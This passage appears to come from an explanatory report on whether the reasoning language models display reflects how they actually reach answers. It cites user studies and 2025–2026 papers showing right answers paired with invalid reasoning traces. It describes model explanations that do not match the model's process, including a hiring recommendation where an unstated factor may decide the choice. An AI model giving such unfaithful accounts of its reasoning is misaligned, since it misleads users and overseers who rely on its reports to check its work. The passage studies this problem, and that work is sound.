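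Explanations of other machine learning systems fall in between. Haag distinguishes systems that people can read directly from those that need a separate explanation method. Such a method may change the inputs and record how the prediction changes. This gives real information about the system's behaviour but does not show its full calculation.

Many users do not make this distinction. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its supporting details as an at least partly accurate account of how it had reached its answer, while three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea. Palod and colleagues asked people whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the reasoning traces but 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards.

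A model can give a right answer with reasoning that does not support it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026) trained small language models on school-level mathematics problems for which a program could check every step. On problems like those in the training data, right answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid reasoning, although the models had learned only from valid examples and had no incentive to hide anything. Other models trained on partly scrambled reasoning were almost as accurate, but none of their reasoning passed the check. The percentages may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger.

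Displayed reasoning can still be informative. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that one model, given another's reasoning, could predict the other's answers more than 90% of the time, and that the reasoning mentioned clues the researchers had planted in the answer options. The paper treats this reasoning as "soft evidence" of how a model works, because passing these tests does not prove that the reasoning is complete or accurate.

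In late 2026, users still had no dependable way to tell from the displayed text whether it matched the process behind an answer. Kim and colleagues had pointed out in 2025 that nobody can judge this reliably without access to the model's internals, and the findings of September 2026 give users no reason to assume a match. Judging is harder still for users who see only a summary, because it may also omit or obscure a flaw in the original reasoning.

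When a model's explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer, how much the mismatch matters depends on what the user can check. A user can test each step of a mathematical solution, and a valid solution supports the answer however the model reached it. If a step is invalid, the answer may still be right, and a careful user might reject a correct answer. When a model recommends which job applicant to hire, the user can check the stated facts about each applicant, but not whether an unmentioned factor decided the choice.
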